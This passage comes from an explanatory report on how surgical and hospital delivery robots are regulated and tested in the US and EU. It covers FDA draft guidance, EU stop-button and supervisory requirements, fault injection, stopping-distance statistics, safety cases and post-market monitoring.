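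| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines sold in the EU | Law, applicable from 20 January 2027 |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Surgical robots | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including mobile servants | Voluntary standard |

Makers often follow the voluntary standards because that is the easiest way to satisfy the binding rules. The FDA keeps a list of standards it recognises, which it modified in August 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). Under EU law, a machine that meets a standard the European Commission has listed for this purpose is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements.

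### The FDA's draft on surgical robots

The FDA posted its draft guidance on 24 September 2026. It appears to be the agency's first formal guidance on surgical robots, according to the insurer Medmarc's summary, *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), although a Californian hospital first used a surgical robot in 1992. The agency had outlined the issues in a discussion paper, *Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices* (2015).

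Kelly (2026) reports in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* that the 50-page draft describes what makers should submit about a system's stability and latency, control of its instruments' motion and position, software, wireless links, cybersecurity and user training. Latency is the delay between the surgeon's hand movement and the instrument's response. If an instrument moves at 20 mm/s with a delay of 0.2 s, it travels 4 mm after the surgeon's hand stops. A congested data link can lengthen the delay without any part breaking, so a low average delay is not enough. The robot also needs to hold still when the delay reaches a set limit, and the maker needs a test that shows it does.

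The draft covers robots that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It excludes autonomous robots and those whose surgeon is outside the operating room, though the FDA says some of its recommendations may be relevant to them. The draft probably would not cover SRT-H, the learned system that clipped and cut on pig gallbladders. A maker can depart from FDA guidance, even final guidance, if it shows in another way that its device meets the legal requirements. Few makers will want to, since the agency's reviewers work from the same guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that AI and surgical robots are among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

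### Machines that act without a surgeon

The FDA held its workshop on the excluded robotic devices on 2 and 3 December. It had authorised more than 50 robotic systems by then, according to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. The agency wanted to hear about users' experience and exchange ideas that could help it evaluate benefits and risks. The planned topics included terminology and key technical considerations. If the agency is still discussing terminology, a rule on how these devices must stop is probably years away.

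Autonomous surgical robots may arrive sooner. In August, the US health research agency ARPA-H announced grants of up to $175.3 million over five years for them, including robots that would treat strokes from inside blood vessels, according to Medmarc.

Remote surgery has similar gaps. In March, the Society of Robotic Surgery (2026) asked a regulatory panel how to deal with latency, connectivity, cybersecurity and "fail-safe transition". If the link to a distant surgeon fails, the robot can hold its instruments still, but someone in the room then has to take over. The robot's maker can show that the instruments hold still, but not that a small rural hospital will have a surgeon ready at night. The panel also had to consider which problems concern the device and which concern infrastructure, licensing or liability.

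The FDA has more experience with devices that automatically measure something in a patient, calculate a response and deliver it, such as systems that adjust a ventilator or give fluids. RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance* describes the draft guidance for these devices, which the FDA finalised in 2023. Like robots, these devices sense, decide and act, so the guidance is a useful precedent. But they usually control one or two measurable quantities, such as blood oxygen, and there is no comparable measure of whether an instrument is about to cut the right tube.

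In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper would grade their risk partly by what the software does, from giving information to acting autonomously, and partly by the consequences of relying on it, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). A robot that suggests a dressing to a nurse would rank as lower risk than one that applies it. The paper also covers foundation models. It is neither policy nor draft guidance, according to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, and Covington thinks formal guidance could be several steps away.

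Binding American rules on restraint are easier to find for single types of device. In September 2026, the FDA published the classification of a robot for ear, nose and throat surgery, which defines the class as devices that leave the surgeon in direct physical control of the instrument. Innolitics' *Galen ES Cooperative Surgical Assistant Platform*, which reproduces FDA data, explains that the robot holds forceps where the surgeon puts them until the operator moves them again. If the maker changed the robot to move the forceps by itself, it would no longer fit the definition, and the maker could not rely on this classification to sell it.

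### A stop button and a supervisor in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. A button that cut a surgical robot's power while an instrument was holding an artery would not meet this requirement. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system.

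Article 14 sets no response time or integrity level, and it does not require the stop to be independent of the AI. A button that only sends a stop request to the planner's own computer might therefore comply. Article 15 gives more support for separate equipment because it mentions backup and fail-safe plans, but only as one possible way to make a system robust.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as August 2028. A month later, it proposed applying most of the Act's duties to medical devices only through the rules for those devices. On either timetable, makers of surgical robots do not yet have to comply with Article 14.

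The Machinery Regulation is more specific, and it will apply sooner. Where a machine's control system has "self-evolving behaviour", the maker must meet three requirements:

- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- It must be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

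The Regulation does not define "self-evolving" precisely. The term clearly covers a planner that keeps learning while the robot is in use. It is less clear whether it covers a planner that the company retrains at its headquarters and sends out as a fixed update, though the update could change the robot's behaviour just as much.

The rules for assessing a machine before sale give makers a reason to keep restraints simple. An outside body must assess a self-evolving system that performs a safety function. If a conventional scanner performs that function and the learned model only plans the route, the maker can generally do the assessment itself. For the delivery robot, this second design is safer and also cheaper to bring to market.

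The Regulation also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function. This lets a person remotely receive information from the machine, stop it, start it or send it to a safe position, and the machine must not operate when the function is inactive. Under a strict reading, this last requirement could make a delivery robot stop in a lift doorway whenever the Wi-Fi drops. Letting the robot move slowly to the nearest alcove first would serve the purpose better, but makers will need regulators to confirm that this counts as stopping.

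### Where the technical standards strain

IEC 80601-2-77 adds requirements for surgical robots to IEC 60601-1, the general standard for electrical medical equipment. The general standard requires that no single fault create an unacceptable risk. It also requires the maker to identify the device's essential performance, meaning the clinical functions whose loss would endanger the patient. For a robot that holds tissue, keeping its grip would be one of these functions.

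In a draft manual for an older da Vinci model, Intuitive (2014) describes stops of differing severity. The emergency stop produces a fault from which the team can recover. A separate button on the back of the cart removes all power, and the team then has to restart the system. If someone unplugs the cart, the robot continues on its battery with basic functions only. The battery is meant for safely removing the instruments from the patient, not for finishing the operation.

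Learned control fits this scheme poorly because the scheme starts from faults, and if SRT-H mistook an artery for the duct, every part would still be working. The maker could treat the mistake itself as the fault and show that the patient would still be safe, but then something outside the model would have to recognise the artery, and no separate mechanism can yet do so reliably.

The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots that fetch and carry, but not medical devices. It lists incorrect autonomous decisions as a hazard, which makers can address by making the decisions more reliable or by limiting their effects. For the delivery robot, better patient recognition would make decisions more reliable, and the locked medicine drawer would limit the effect of a wrong one. If the company retrained the robot, only the drawer's test results would still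 be valid.

### Listing hazards and causing faults on purpose

A maker's evidence starts with a list of what could go wrong. Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 investigation, later developed a method for building this list. For each command, the maker asks how people could be hurt if the machine fails to give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time, or ends it too soon. The table applies these questions to the delivery robot's command to brake.

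| What happens to the brake command | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| The robot never gives it | The robot hits a patient |
| The robot gives it without cause | The robot blocks a lift that an emergency team needs |
| The robot gives it late | The robot stops after contact |
| The robot ends it too soon | The robot drags someone caught under its base |

The last row resembles the Cruise crash, in which no part had broken.

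The maker then causes faults deliberately, a method called fault injection. On the delivery robot, technicians could unplug the scanner, crush a cable or bridge a relay so that it behaves as if welded. In a more revealing test, they record the scanner's data in an empty corridor, play the recording to the safety controller and put a dummy in front of the robot. The robot will drive into the dummy if the controller checks only that data keep arriving. Adding a counter that must increase with each scan lets the controller detect the repeated data and stop the robot.

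Makers use the results to calculate the failure rate. Suppose the parts of the protective stop develop dangerous faults at a combined rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the safety controller catches 490 of 500 injected faults, or 98%. The rate of undetected dangerous faults is then about 10⁻⁵ × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within performance level d. If the controller caught only 85%, the rate would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, too high for that level. The calculation assumes that the injected faults resemble those that occur in service, but they may not, because technicians inject only the faults they can think of.

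No list of injected faults can represent everything a learned planner might do, so a maker can test a protective stop by replacing the planner with a program that always sends the worst command, such as full speed towards the dummy. If the stop still works, it doesn't matter much which planner the maker installs later. This method can't test a guardrail, because a guardrail's miss rate depends on the kinds of mistake the planner makes.

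### Measuring the stop

The delivery robot's stopping distance of 0.53 m is a calculated figure. Actual distances vary with the load, floor and brake condition, so the maker has to measure them in the worst conditions it intends to allow. Suppose the measured distances on a level floor with the heaviest load average 0.55 m, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m. A common precaution is to add three standard deviations, which gives 0.64 m.

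That figure could be too low if the stops don't follow a bell curve, for example because one wheel occasionally slips. The maker can avoid assuming any particular curve by using the longest stop it has measured instead. By the 3/n rule, after about 300 independent stops it can say with 95% confidence that no more than 1% of stops will be longer than that. At 30 s each, the test takes two and a half hours.

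Showing that at most one stop in a hundred exceeds the longest one measured is still weak assurance for a machine that brakes many times a day. Showing that at most one in 10,000 does would take about 30,000 test stops. A maker may do better to investigate why the longest stops were long.

### Arguing from the evidence

A safety case connects these results to a specific claim. For the delivery robot, the claim might be that the base, when moving at up to 1.0 m/s on level floors, stops before touching anyone the scanner can detect. That claim depends on four smaller claims.

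| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects people | Tests with dummies, wheelchairs and people lying down | Feet that stick out above the scanned height |
| The robot stops in the available distance | Measured stops at full load | Brakes that wear faster than expected |
| A fault in the stop parks the robot | Fault injection | A fault that nobody thought to inject |
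| The planner cannot prevent a stop | Wiring diagrams and tests with hostile commands | A later update that gives it access |

The right-hand column is the most valuable part because a reviewer can start there. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, takes this approach. It calls for a safety case, includes prompts about what the maker may have overlooked, and leaves the choice of technology open.

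A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire after refuelling in the air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe and so had failed to look hard for dangers. Someone with a reason to find flaws should review the safety case, which is a good argument for outside assessment even where EU law lets a maker assess itself.

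### After the robot is in use

Tests before sale do not find every problem. Between mid-July and late September 2026, the FDA posted early alerts about ventilator products from three different makers. Ventilators are a mature technology, so makers of autonomous robots should expect to discover at least as many problems after sale.

A hospital can use the safety case to decide what to monitor. If, as in the earlier example, there is one dangerous approach per 1,000 hours, a hundred robots working 18 hours a day should make about 1.8 justified protective stops a day. Six or more in one day would happen by chance about once in a hundred days and would be worth checking. Twenty-five or more in a week, when about 13 are expected, would happen by chance about one week in 750. If that followed an update to the planner, the hospital should restore the old version before investigating.

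The FDA lets medical device makers get some updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes a maker may make and the tests each must pass. For instance, a maker could get permission to retrain a robot's planner as long as the safety controller stays the same and the new planner passes 3,000 hours of supervised driving. According to Covington, the first plans emerged as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them.

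In a 2026 article in *npj Health Systems*, researchers also proposed a six-gate safety framework for autonomous healthcare robots. A journal article can't bind a maker, so the framework will matter only if regulators or hospitals adopt it. But a hospital can set its own gates now. It could hold new delivery robots to 0.3 m/s until they had driven a combined 3,000 hours without a dangerous approach, then allow 0.6 m/s for another 3,000, and only then 1.0 m/s. A fleet of a hundred robots would pass both gates in under four days.

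### Too heavy or too weak

Industry's main complaint is that the FDA's requests are too uniform. Targeted News Service reports that AdvaMed, a trade association for device makers, asked the agency in November 2026 to make its surgical robot guidance more risk-based and less prescriptive. According to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, industry and patient groups also want limits on the guidance's cybersecurity requirements and answers about animal tests and simulation. AdvaMed and another association had raised similar objections to a draft on AI-enabled devices, which they thought addressed complex systems and neglected simpler ones (Eglovitch, 2025, *Industry groups call for changes to FDA’s guidance*).

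They have a point about proportion. A robot that holds a camera still can do much less damage than one that cuts, and every month spent on unnecessary paperwork delays a device that might help patients. Prescriptive tests also become outdated, since a latency test designed for a surgeon's console is of little use for assessing a robot that steers itself. The request on cybersecurity is harder to accept for any robot with a network connection, because someone who can reach the safety controller can disable the stop or trigger it mid-operation. Robots with no such connection could reasonably face lighter cybersecurity requirements.

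Critics on the other side think regulators act too slowly on known problems. In a February petition hosted by Northeastern University's law school, AJRC (2026) asked the FDA to have Intuitive recall its da Vinci 5 robot because of intermittent power loss during operations. It requested a Class I recall, the most serious kind, which the FDA uses when a device has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

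Intuitive (2026) had already said in January that the robot works as intended when the hospital supplies stable power, as the instructions require. The company had nevertheless updated the software, and it reported no related complaints in more than 36,000 procedures since the latest update.

If no power losses occurred in 36,000 procedures, the 3/n rule would put the rate below about one in 12,000. But the record counts only complaints. If one power loss in twenty led to a complaint, roughly the gap between FDA reports and hospital studies of abandoned robotic operations, the rate could be as high as one in 600 procedures. The record is encouraging, but neither it nor the petition's claim of a "reasonable probability" of harm settles the dispute. Hospital logs of every interruption would help more than either.

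Intuitive's answer also depends on where the maker's responsibility ends. IEC 60601-1 requires that interruptions to mains power cause nothing worse than a loss of function. That is enough for many devices, but losing function during an operation may itself be dangerous. A restraint that works only with clean power is therefore incomplete for a machine that holds tissue, even if the instructions mention the power supply. The problem may not be limited to one company, since Synaptic Digest's *J&J Power Failures, FDA Data Rules, and Top QMSR Hot Spots* (2026) examined possible causes of power failures in surgical robots after a safety notice from Johnson & Johnson.

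Another weakness is that the rules fit autonomous robots poorly. SAGES (2025), a society of American gastrointestinal surgeons, argues that regulators designed device classes for products with fixed functions, so hybrids of hardware and AI don't fit naturally into any class. The FDA's draft supports this argument, because its detailed recommendations apply to surgeon-controlled robots, and the robots that would most need restraint are outside its scope.

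The rules can be too heavy for simple, surgeon-controlled devices and too weak for autonomous ones. The FDA could shorten the requirements for the first group with little harm if it used the time saved to write requirements for the second. The gap is largest for hospital delivery robots in the United States, because no agency has to see evidence that their stop function works before they operate around patients. A hospital can close much of this gap through the purchase contract by asking for fault-injection results and measured stopping distances, and by requiring the maker to repeat both tests whenever it changes the safety controller or the brakes.
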